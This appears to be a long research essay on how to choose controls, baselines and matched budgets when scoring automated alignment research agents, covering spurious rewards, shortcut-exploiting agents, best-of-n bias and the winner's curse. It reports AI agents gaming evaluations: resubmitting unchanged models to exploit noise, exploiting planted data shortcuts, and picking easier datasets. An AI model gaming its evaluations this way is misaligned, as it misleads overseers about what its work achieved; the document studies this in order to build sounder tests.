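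An agent that proposed the wrong-answer reward would appear to have closed 48% of the headroom above the untrained model, but the figure would be only 9% if measured from the coin-flip control.

Much of the gain came from a habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, which it could not run, and these answers were correct more often than the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share to 95.6%. Prompting the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" exploited the same habit and added 15 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also question the starting scores of several studies, including this one.

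Random rewards carry no information about which answers are good, so on average they shouldn't push the model in any direction. When they do, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues blame the algorithm. They compared two algorithms that follow the true gradient of expected reward with two, including GRPO, that use shortcuts. With random rewards, performance stayed flat under the first two but changed considerably under the others. GRPO improved the model in one run and made it worse in another. Given a simple choice between two equally good options, GRPO also drifted towards whichever was more probable at the start.

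A likely cause is clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can grow in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to do. Shao and colleagues give the same explanation, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the effect is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues found little or no benefit for Llama.

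Memorised test questions are another possible cause. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated problems.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found that these gains mostly occur when the model can already solve the task within several attempts. The table gives some of their results, with changes in percentage points. BBH is a set of varied reasoning problems, and Operation is a set of puzzles with newly defined rules that neither model appeared to have memorised.

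| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Change with random rewards | Change with correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | +16.7 | +30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | +26.4 | +55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2% | −12.5 | +17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5% | −5.7 | +6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4% | +8.8 | +15.6 |

The rule has exceptions. On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B could hardly solve, random rewards still added 8.7 points. An evaluator therefore can't reliably predict the control's score and has to run the control on the same model and task as the new method.

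A single control run isn't enough either. Mao and colleagues trained one model 16 times on a fixed set of answers with random rewards. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run raised accuracy from 13.5% to 80%. An agent could get such a run by luck and credit the gain to its new reward.

These experiments concern maths, but the same problem could arise with an AAR that proposes a new reward for honesty. If the model already gives honest answers more often than dishonest ones, reinforcement learning might strengthen that tendency whatever the reward. The control would be to repeat the training with the rewards shuffled among the answers, which keeps the overall reward rate the same and removes only the connection between reward and honesty.

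### Shortcuts in the weak-to-strong study

A method can also score well by solving an easier problem in the data than the intended one. In Anthropic's April 2026 study, Wen and colleagues tried to prevent this by balancing correct and incorrect code at every difficulty level, so that an agent couldn't predict correctness from difficulty alone. They also collected the code from many language models, so that a method couldn't rely on the style of just one.

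The agents exploited that variety by working out how to group the programs by the model that had written them, and which groups contained more correct programs. They also wrote and ran tests to check directly whether the code worked. Like the most-frequent-answer rule on the maths data, these shortcuts didn't require a strong model to learn from a weak one, and none of the researchers had predicted them.

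Testing on harder or unfamiliar problems didn't expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns held there. A suite could have denied credit for judging code by its author and for choosing the most frequent answer by including both rules as trivial predictors. Suppose the weak teacher scores 0.60, the fully supervised student 0.90 and the most-frequent-answer rule 0.84. An agent that uses the rule has a PGR of 0.80 but earns no credit if the suite includes that rule.

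Whether the rule is legitimate depends on the claim. Choosing the most frequent answer is a sensible way to solve maths problems, and Shao and colleagues gained 27.1 points by using it as a reward. The rule is a strong baseline for a developer who wants a better maths checker, but it is a control for a claim about weak supervision because it doesn't use the teacher's labels.

Trivial predictors can only catch shortcuts that someone has thought of. A more general control for this study would be to shuffle the weak teacher's labels and run the agent's method again. Choosing the most frequent answer or running tests on the code would work just as well without real labels, so this control would expose both shortcuts even if nobody had anticipated them. It would also flag legitimate methods that draw out the student model's existing capabilities, so the evaluator should examine a method that scores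 well on shuffled labels before rejecting it.

### Planted shortcuts

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted such shortcuts in small prediction tasks and measured how often seven agents took them. Each task had a public test set and a hidden second test set without the shortcuts. Judge models classified the agent's final solution as exploiting a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

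In the first task, each example belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. The value to predict is

y = β · x + b + noise

where x holds the example's features and b is an offset specific to the entity. An agent can learn β, which also works for new entities. It can also average the known values for each entity, which captures b but is useless for entities it hasn't encountered. Agents exploited this overlap in 82.5% of runs. In the second task, the public test examples had near-copies in the training data, and agents exploited them in 72.5% of runs.

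The third task works like a shuffled-label control. Its labels are coin flips, so no method can reliably exceed 50% accuracy without cheating. The judges found exploitation in only 16.3% of these runs. In those runs, the typical gap between public and hidden accuracy was 25 points, compared with half a point in the other runs.

These rates don't measure dishonesty, because averaging by group is an ordinary modelling technique and the agents' instructions mentioned it in a sample experiment log. A second version of the prompt warned against such shortcuts but reduced the rate by only 6.2 points, so a warning is a poor substitute for a better test.

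The first task also shows that adding a shortcut to the baseline suite doesn't always solve the problem. Averaging by entity gets close to the best possible public score, so an agent that learned β properly would score lower and earn nothing, even though it would do better on new entities, which is the ability the task should reward. When a trivial predictor does this well, the evaluator should remove the shortcut from the test data, as Prasad and colleagues did in their hidden set, and then check that the predictor has lost its advantage.

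### A random agent and a selected set of games

The choice of test cases can bias a comparison with a random control too. MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 text-based games that measures harmful behaviour as well as points. Its creators reported that an agent trained to maximise points behaved less morally than one that acted at random. The random agent is a reasonable control for the claim that pursuing points causes harm, but the reported averages cover only 30 games, which the creators picked because agents trained to maximise points behaved badly in them.

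Selecting games this way can produce a difference where there is none overall. Suppose the trained agent is more harmful than the random one in some games and less harmful in others, with the differences normally distributed around zero. The 30 games with the largest differences would then average about 1.3 standard deviations above zero. The selected games show that points and harm can go together, but only the results for all 134 games could show whether they usually do.

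The benchmark's comparison with language-model agents can't separate the effect of pursuing points from the effect of practice. The reward-trained agent practised each game for at least 50,000 steps, or roughly 500 playthroughs, while the language models had no practice and received only the current scene.

### Which control fits which claim

The right control removes the mechanism named in the claim and keeps everything else the same. These five controls cover the most common claims in automated alignment research.

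| Claim | Control | What could still produce a high score |
|---|---|---|
| A direction steers a model towards a concept | Many random directions of the same length | Any disturbance of that size |
| A probe detects a property in a model's activations | The same probe trained on shuffled labels | Memorisation, or test examples that also appear in training |
| A new reward teaches a behaviour | The same training with shuffled rewards | Habits that training strengthens anyway |
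| An interpretability method reveals what a model has learned | The same method on an untrained network | Patterns in the input text |
| A method solves the intended task | A classifier that uses only surface features, such as length or source | Shortcuts in the data |

An untrained network is a demanding control because its activations still depend on the words it receives. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found features in networks with random weights. If an agent's method finds equally convincing features in such a network, the features it finds in the trained model aren't evidence of anything that model learned.

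A surface-feature classifier is useful because the evaluator doesn't have to guess the exact shortcut. The evaluator can give it the length of each answer, the source of each example and the frequency of each word, and train it to find any pattern that predicts the label. It might have found the link between authorship and correctness in the weak-to-strong study if the source model had been included as a feature, but it would have missed the most-frequent-answer rule unless someone had thought to count how often each answer occurred.

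## Equal compute, tuning and information

Even when a comparator suits the claim, an agent may train its own method for longer, try more versions of it, or use data that the comparator never received. Any of these advantages can produce a winning margin that has little to do with the method itself.

### Five budgets

Most of these differences fall under five budgets.

| Budget | What it covers | Example of a mismatch |
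|---|---|---|
| Training compute per run | GPU time or arithmetic operations in one training run | Ten GPU-hours against one |
| Number of attempts | Every setting, prompt, checkpoint and random seed tried before choosing the best | 150 versions against one |
| Inference cost | Text generated, answers sampled and extra models called for each question | The best of eight answers against a single answer |
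| Labelled data | Examples with known answers, whether for training, tuning or prompting | A probe with 1,000 labels against a monitor with none |
| Access | Weights, activations or text only | Editing activations against prompting through a company's interface |

Methods can match on one budget and still differ widely on others. In the August AAR study, Chen and colleagues gave every method the same half-hour of training on one GPU, and inference compute was probably similar too. But the winner was the best of roughly 150 methods, while each human idea got one attempt. A standard recipe run once with its published settings would have been at the same disadvantage.

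Extra attempts can raise a score even when nothing changes between them. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that noise would raise its score.

### Starting scores that were too low

The best-documented mismatches come from reinforcement learning for maths, where researchers usually compare a trained model with the same model before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores reported in seven prominent 2025 papers against scores from the models' developer or a standardized evaluation. Most of the reported scores were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when evaluated correctly.

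One of the seven was the study of random rewards by Shao and colleagues, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured 64.3% for the same model. With that higher baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2, and the gain from rewarding only the right answer format from 16.4 to 1.5.

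Another of the seven, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), reported that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on the same benchmark. Hochlehnert and colleagues reported 51.7% for the untrained model, which would cut the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9.

These corrections combine a starting score from one evaluation with a trained score from another. A better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too, so the true gains could be larger than the corrected ones. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained weights and the models' individual answers, so that others could evaluate both models in the same way.

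Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for a range of published models, and some scored below the models they were trained from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, scored 84.9% on MATH-500, while Open-RS3, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, scored 84.2%. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the starting model scored 28.7% and L1-Exact, another trained version, scored 24.4%.

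Neither result shows that reinforcement learning made the model worse at maths in general. The Open-RS3 difference is within the noise, and L1's developers had prioritized shorter answers over accuracy. But the re-evaluation found no significant improvement from Open-RS, whose developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks.

Other gains held up. Oat-Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, closing 42% of the gap between the original model's score and 100%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%, so Oat-Zero would earn no reward if that version were the baseline. That comparison would be unequal in another way, though, because Qwen's developers almost certainly used far more training data.

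Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how much a score changes when the model stays the same. Scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points across random seeds for sampling answers. The variation was largest on benchmarks with only 30 or 40 questions, where each question is worth about three points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, changed accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware changed it by up to 8.

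They recommend running at least ten seeds on small benchmarks and tuning the temperature separately for each model. Using a single temperature for every method favours whichever method works best at that temperature.

Even a careful evaluation may miss a model's best score before training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance by 19.4%. That prompt beat every existing prompt the researchers tried, including the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation. Researchers therefore need to search for good prompts for the untrained model before measuring what training added.

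### Tokens, samples and answer format

Some apparent gains depend on the token limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on physics and competition maths. The trained models did better partly because they finished more answers within the token limit, and the untrained models closed most of that gap when they had more tokens. Where the untrained models already had enough tokens, the gain came from answering correctly more often. Training rarely let a model solve problems it had failed in all eight earlier tries.

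The number of answers per question matters even more. Researchers often report pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, its pass@1 is 0.30 and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that studies often allow the trained model many more answers than the untrained one. Several well-known gaps between trained and untrained models shrink or disappear when both get the same number of answers.

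The errors don't always favour the new method. Tu and colleagues re-evaluated a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia and got 39.3% on one maths benchmark, where its developers had reported 48.0%. On another, they got 85.7%, above the reported 79.3%.

A trained model can also learn where the scoring program looks for the answer. Many such programs look first for a letter inside a LaTeX box, a format common in maths. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, scored the same outputs with public scoring programs and with one that also accepts an answer stated in ordinary text. The outputs came from four pairs of models, with about seven billion parameters each, answering multiple-choice questions outside maths.

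Lyu pooled the comparisons in which the public programs reported a clear gain and Lyu's program could read enough of both models' answers. The average gain from reinforcement learning was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82% of the reported gain came from a change of format. The share was still 79% when the prompt asked for the box, so a plain instruction would not have fixed the comparison. It was 77% when language models read the answers independently, and 75% when Lyu included every comparison with a nonzero reported gain.

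Lyu generated the outputs with new prompts, so these percentages don't apply directly to published results. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. Still, rescoring stored answers needs no GPU, so an evaluator could easily check whether an agent's fine-tune has improved a model's answers or just their format.

### Bugs and borrowed settings

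A baseline can have the same nominal budget as the new method and still waste most of it. Researchers usually train reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) identifies two software bugs that had weakened the fine-tuning baseline in many comparisons with newer methods. Papers on several of these methods, which blend the two stages, had reported better results than the baseline.

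The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, a program can split each batch of examples into micro-batches, add up their gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights), and update the model once. When DeepSpeed kept the optimizer's data in ordinary memory instead of on the GPU, only the first micro-batch's gradients reached the optimizer. With four micro-batches, three quarters of the examples would have had no effect. The blended methods ran on different software, so the bug affected only the baseline.

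The other bug averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. Suppose one mini-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average is 1.1, but the bug gives 1.5, so short answers have too much influence.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correcting both bugs raised the fine-tuned model's average across six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0, mostly because of the DeepSpeed fix. The corrected two-stage method averaged 57.0 on maths, compared with 53.2 for the best blended method. On Llama-3.1-8B, it led 43.7 to 21.5. A version with a tenth of the reinforcement learning steps still beat the blended methods on maths while using less compute.

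Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the five blended methods and took the other scores from the original papers, so their comparison isn't perfectly matched either. On benchmarks outside maths, one blended method, SRFT, scored 62.5 and the two-stage method scored 59.9.

SRFT's developers also weakened their baseline through their choice of training settings, independently of any bug. They fine-tuned it with a learning rate ten times lower than the one in rival papers, a batch size twice as large and a different schedule. Switching to the rival papers' settings raised the baseline by 5.5 points and cut SRFT's lead over fine-tuning from 7.6 points to 2.1.

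Under-tuned baselines have misled researchers who study optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to a model's weights. Researchers have claimed that many optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that tuning only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe made training of a small model up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the other optimizers.

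In one study, researchers tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers equally thoroughly, adjusting one setting at a time until no change improved the results. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

Giving every method the same settings would not have been fair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a rival optimizer. An evaluator that copies the agent's learning rate into the baseline would make the same mistake. Stopping early is also risky, because the ranking of two optimizers sometimes reversed before the end of training.

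The problem is older than language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a 2024 review by McGreivy and Hakim of machine-learning methods for solving partial differential equations, such as those describing fluids. The review found that of 76 papers claiming their method was faster than standard numerical methods, 60 understated how well the standard methods perform.

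### The same hardware, hours and evaluator

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest matched design for research agents so far. Each of its ten tasks gives the agent a research repository with a working training algorithm. The agent has four hours on one GPU to rewrite the code, and it can test its ideas on a proxy that takes less compute than the final metric. The benchmark then runs the code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scores the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent can't access. The baseline is the repository's own algorithm, run with the same hardware, time limit and evaluator.

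A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the repository's original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Six systems made 290 attempts in 29 configurations. Of these attempts, 124 scored below the original algorithm, including 19 that produced no usable model, so at most 57% beat it. The average score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original algorithm's score to a perfect one.

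On one task, only two of 29 attempts scored above the repository's supervised fine-tuning. On another, 28 of 29 beat its method for combining 72 image classifiers, which takes the mean of all their weights. That method is a weak baseline even when hardware is equal. In one agent's own tests, the best single classifier beat it, and an established technique that adds classifiers to the average only when they help did better still.

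Equal compute limits also don't guarantee that both sides use the same amount of compute. In the pruning task, the original algorithm removes some of a language model's weights in a single pass and stops. One agent added further training after the removal, which brought perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) down from 53.4 to about 13. Both sides had a limit of twelve hours, but the original algorithm had no way to use the extra time. A comparison with pruning followed by ordinary fine-tuning would have tested the agent's idea better.

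The original algorithm and the agents' methods also differed in their use of labelled data. In a task of moving through a game board, the original algorithm used reinforcement learning. The agents with perfect scores generated boards, labelled every step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. This was a good solution, but it doesn't show that the agents found a better way to learn from rewards.

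The original algorithm also got no tuning, while the agents had four hours to experiment. Chi and colleagues classified 263 submissions by what they changed. The 141 that changed only settings such as training length, learning rate or checkpoint choice averaged 0.126, which gives a rough idea of what tuning alone might add. The 122 that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226. Stronger systems made changes of the second kind more often, so part of the difference may reflect the agents' general ability.

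### The expected best of n attempts

A single score can't show how much tuning it took. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the score a researcher should expect from the best of n attempts. If V is the score of one randomly chosen configuration, the chance that all n attempts score at most v is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best score is then

E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

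where the sum runs over the possible scores. A researcher can estimate these probabilities from tuning runs that have already finished, so the curve needs no new experiments.

Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression and a small neural network on the task of sorting film-review sentences into five levels of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for up to about ten attempts, and the neural network was ahead after that. A developer who can make only five attempts should therefore choose logistic regression, and one who can make 50 should choose the neural network.

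Crossovers also appear when the budget is measured in time. In another of their experiments, simple word vectors were best for budgets under two hours, and adding a frozen language model was best between about six hours and a day. With ten days, it was better to fine-tune the language model as well.

An AAR that tries 150 versions of its method and runs the baseline once is comparing the best of many attempts with a single attempt. Suppose both methods have the same normal distribution of scores, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 150 attempts should beat a single baseline run by about 0.13, even though neither method is better. If the baseline gets 20 attempts, the expected lead falls to about 0.04. Some of any lead may be luck on the test questions, which needs a separate correction.

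The estimate itself has a flaw. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula underestimates the expected best score on average when n is greater than 1. It in effect draws runs with replacement, so it can count the same run twice. Their unbiased version sorts the B finished runs from worst to best, V₁ to V_B, and averages the best score over every possible set of n different runs:

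estimate = Σ V_j × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. For five runs scoring 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the original formula gives an expected best-of-two score of 0.606, while the average of the higher score in each of the ten possible pairs is 0.62.

The bias can move or hide a crossover. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations with 25 runs, the original formula picked the wrong one of two neural networks at budgets of 20 to 25 attempts. The usual bootstrap confidence intervals also fail. With 50 runs, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at n = 20.

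Both formulas assume attempts are independent random draws. This suits a baseline tuned by random search, but an AAR learns from each score before making its next proposal. For an AAR, an evaluator would have to run the whole search several times and average the best score so far across runs at each number of attempts.

### What a suite would cost

Matched tuning is affordable at the scale of the August study. Suppose a suite has six comparators, each with 20 tuning runs and three final runs with different random seeds, and each run takes half an hour on one GPU:

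6 × (20 + 3) × 0.5 = 69 GPU-hours

Training 150 agent methods for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, so the suite would nearly double the training compute for one failure. The total cost would rise much less, because it includes running the agents. Five agents at $4 an hour each cost $960 over the full 48 hours. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, training the agents' methods adds $225, and the suite would add another $207, or about 17%. Scoring the 138 comparator models would cost extra.

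The estimate is too high for prompts and other comparators that need no training. Agents working on the same failure and target model can also share one suite, which would use about seven GPU-hours per search if ten searches shared it.

The reference score is the best result from six comparators with 20 tuning runs each, so the 150 agent methods are compared with the best of 120 runs, not 20. Giving each comparator 150 runs would take 459 GPU-hours. If a comparator's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, its expected best would rise by only about 0.02.

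With twelve-hour runs, as in *AI4AI-Bench*, the same suite would take 1,656 GPU-hours. Tuning with half-hour runs and reserving the full twelve hours for the final seeds would reduce this to 276, but the best settings for a short run may not be best for a long one. The reversals that Wen, Hall and colleagues reported suggest keeping two or three configurations for the full-length runs.

### When equal budgets are the wrong rule

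Sometimes a method's only advantage is that it needs less compute or labelled data. The probes that Google DeepMind tested for Gemini had slightly more errors than the best prompted monitor but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Forcing both to use the same compute would mean either severely limiting the monitor or giving the probe compute that it can't use. Similarly, if a new detector supposedly learns from fewer examples, the evaluator should compare it with a probe at 10, 100 and 1,000 labels.

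Some baselines stop improving well before they use up the agent's budget. An honesty prompt might get no better after 30 phrasings, in which case the evaluator has no reason to try 120 more. The agent's budget should be an upper limit for the baseline, which may use less if the evaluator checks that more effort would not have helped.

In other cases, a developer might accept a higher cost for a better result. The hypothetical figures below show why a single ranking can mislead.

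| Method | Honesty score | GPU-hours for search and training | Inference cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.52 | 0 | 1 |
| Honesty prompt | 0.64 | less than 1 | 1.05 |
| Tuned fine-tune | 0.68 | 11.5 | 1 |
| Agent's method | 0.75 | 75 | 1 |
| Honesty prompt, with a judge choosing from eight answers | 0.78 | less than 1 | 9 |

The agent's method is the best choice for a developer who can generate only one answer per question, and it closes 22% of the headroom above the fine-tune. A developer who can use nine times as much compute per answer would do better with the prompt and the judge. Readers would miss the first result if a report gave only the highest score, and the second if it left out the judge.

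Training and inference costs also trade off. At $3 per GPU-hour, the tuned fine-tune costs about $35 once. At $0.10 per million input tokens, a 200-token honesty prompt costs $0.00002 per conversation. The fine-tune becomes cheaper after about 1.7 million conversations, so the better choice depends on how much the developer expects the model to be used.

Whether to count the agent's search compute depends on the claim. Someone who reuses the winning recipe needs only one half-hour run, so the 75 GPU-hours of search matter little to a developer choosing a method. They matter much more when judging whether the agent is a good researcher, because a search using less compute might have found something equally good. Chi and colleagues plot each score against the number of tokens the agent generated and report dollar costs. Higher spending didn't explain the systems' ranking. Claude Opus 5 led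 with a median cost of $181 per configuration, while GPT-5.6 Sol came second at $434.

Plotting score against resource use is more informative than forcing every method to use the same amount. But the evaluator should choose which resource to plot before the search starts, because an agent choosing among five could probably find at least one that makes a mediocre method look efficient.

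## Choosing the suite and turning it into a reward

The evaluator should also fix the comparators before the search starts, because an agent's method will tend to look good against comparators the agent picked itself. A workable rule is to require every comparator that a developer could use in the situation the claim describes, with no more access or data than the new method uses. Each suite needs a control that removes the claimed mechanism. Other comparators are optional unless the claim mentions them. For example, if the claim is that a method controls models better than steering does, the suite must include steering.

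### Which comparators each claim requires

| Claim about the new method | Required comparators | Optional comparators | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| It changes a model's behaviour | Untrained model; tuned system prompt; ordinary fine-tuning; a plain version of the agent's own recipe; the best prompt and fine-tune combined; the agent's training with shuffled labels or rewards | Steering; several answers with a judge choosing one | Prompts get text only. Fine-tunes get the weights and the agent's training data. |
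| It detects a property | Linear probe; prompted monitor; the two in a cascade; a probe trained on shuffled labels; a surface-feature classifier | Fine-tuned monitor; nonlinear probe; asking the model directly (required for hidden goals) | Probes get activations and the agent's labels. Monitors get all the text a developer would have. |
| It explains what a model is doing | An explanation written from the transcript alone; the same method applied to an untrained network | Linear probe for a known concept; search over the training data | The rival explanation gets text only. The control gets activations. |
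| It helps an auditor find hidden behaviour | The same auditor with ordinary chat; the same auditor with the best black-box tool | Other tools that use the model's internals | Every auditor gets the same target models, helper models and number of steps. |

An explanation has no score of its own, so the evaluator has to turn it into predictions. It can give the explanation to a separate model, the predictor, and ask what the target model will do on new inputs. The required comparator is the same predictor given only the transcript, and the explanation adds measurable value only if it improves the predictions.

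The evaluator also has to decide which row of the table applies, since an agent could present a weak training method as an explanation to avoid comparison with the prompt and fine-tune baselines. In the August AAR study, each agent finalized a short paper before any results existed, and Chen and colleagues used a second monitor to reject methods whose code differed materially from the paper. An evaluator could read the claim from that paper and assign the suite before training begins.

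### Why the best comparator sets the reference

In the earlier hypothetical honesty test, the agent's method scores 0.75. Suppose further tuning has raised the prompt's score from 0.64 to 0.66 and the fine-tune's from 0.68 to 0.71. The evaluator has also run DPO, which scores 0.73, and a random control (the agent's own training with shuffled labels), which scores 0.54.

| Reference | Reference score | Agent's credit |
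|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Random control | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Average of all five comparators | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Honesty prompt | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| DPO | 0.73 | 0.07 |

Measuring from the best comparator lowers the agent's credit from 0.48 to 0.02/0.27, or 0.07. This is the right figure for a developer, who would otherwise use DPO and so gains only the method's improvement over it. A full suite would also include a prompt combined with DPO, which could lower the credit further.

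The comparators' average score is a poor reference because nobody can deploy an average and because weak comparators lower it. Adding a second random control with a score of 0.54 would raise the agent's credit from 0.32 to 0.35 without any change to its method. Adding a comparator can never lower the maximum score, so the only drawback of a long list is that it uses more of the budget.

If the agent could choose the reference, it could pick the untrained model and keep its 0.48. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how two systems that automate whole research projects make a similar choice. The study created 20 datasets for an invented symbol-sorting task, in five levels of difficulty, and asked each system to choose four for its experiments. Without reference scores, The AI Scientist v2 made 18% of its choices from the easiest level. When the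 prompt listed the best known score on each dataset, this rose to 47%. The other system, Agent Laboratory, chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. Both systems ran on models that are now old, and neither pattern is necessarily strategic, but a reference shouldn't depend on the order of a list either.

When there are several benchmarks, the evaluator should combine each method's scores across them before picking the best comparator. Suppose a prompt scores 0.80 and 0.50 on two benchmarks, a fine-tune scores 0.60 and 0.70, and the agent's method scores 0.75 and 0.72. The agent's method averages 0.735 and beats the other two, which both average 0.65. If the evaluator instead took the best comparator score on each benchmark, the reference would average 0.75, and the agent would lose to a pair of scores that no single comparator achieved.

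Comparators also have to pass the same capability gate as the agent's method. Without that gate, a model fine-tuned to refuse every request would get a perfect score on jailbreaks, and no useful method could beat it.

### How much of the margin is luck

A credit of 0.07 is probably too high, because it is based on a score of 0.75 that the agent picked as the best of many noisy scores. Suppose the agent made 150 attempts and each score has a standard error of 0.02, about what a test of 470 pass-or-fail questions would give. If the attempts are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will exceed the true one by about 2.65 × 0.02 = 0.053 on average, which is more than the agent's 0.02 gain over DPO.

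If all 150 attempts were exactly as good as DPO, the best of them would typically score about 0.78. A best score of 0.75 would be typical if their true scores were all about 0.70, which is worse than DPO's.

Real attempts differ in quality, and this reduces the role of luck because the highest score then more often belongs to a good method. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard result from statistics to this case. It implies that the best score is too high by an average of

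κe² / √(s² + e²)

where e is the standard deviation of the measurement error, s is the standard deviation of the methods' true scores, and κ is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution (2.65 for 150 draws). With e = 0.02 and s = 0.05, the result is about 0.02. So even when the attempts vary a lot in quality, luck could account for the agent's whole gain over DPO.

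Only the error specific to each attempt belongs in e. Methods tested on the same questions share some luck, which can't put one ahead of another. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the attempt-specific error made up roughly half of the variance in a measured gain. If the same were true here, luck would lift the best of 150 equally good attempts by 0.037 instead of 0.053.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect directly. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting banking requests and solving maths problems. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small, fixed set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final score after 20 rounds was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

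When little real improvement was possible, most or all of a gain measured on 16 questions could disappear on new ones. Starting from an instruction that already worked well, loops with 16 questions reported average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two sorting tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other. GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer, reported gains of 25 points on both tasks when it started from its own best result, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. An evaluator that tuned its honesty prompt this way and trusted the reported score would set the reference much too high.

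### Scoring the winner again

The evaluator can remove this bias by scoring the winner on data that wasn't used to choose it. When the search ends, the agent names one method. The evaluator retrains that method and the strongest comparators with new random seeds, then tests them all on questions that neither side has used. The comparators need this treatment too, because the highest of six noisy scores is also biased upward.

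New seeds matter when the claim is about a recipe. A lucky seed can produce a model that really is better, and a developer who wants only that model can use it. Someone who follows the same recipe later will probably get a worse one.

Testing on fresh questions from the same dataset shows when a good score came from luck, but not when it came from the kind of shortcuts that agents found in the April study of weak-to-strong supervision. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on new datasets.

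Even a fresh score is noisy. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 new questions each, which cost a tenth as many evaluations as the search. This removed the average bias, but the typical error in a single estimate was still 5.7 points, about as large as a typical gain. The evaluator therefore needs a margin that a method must exceed before it earns anything:

credit = max(0, new score − new reference − margin) / (1 − new reference)

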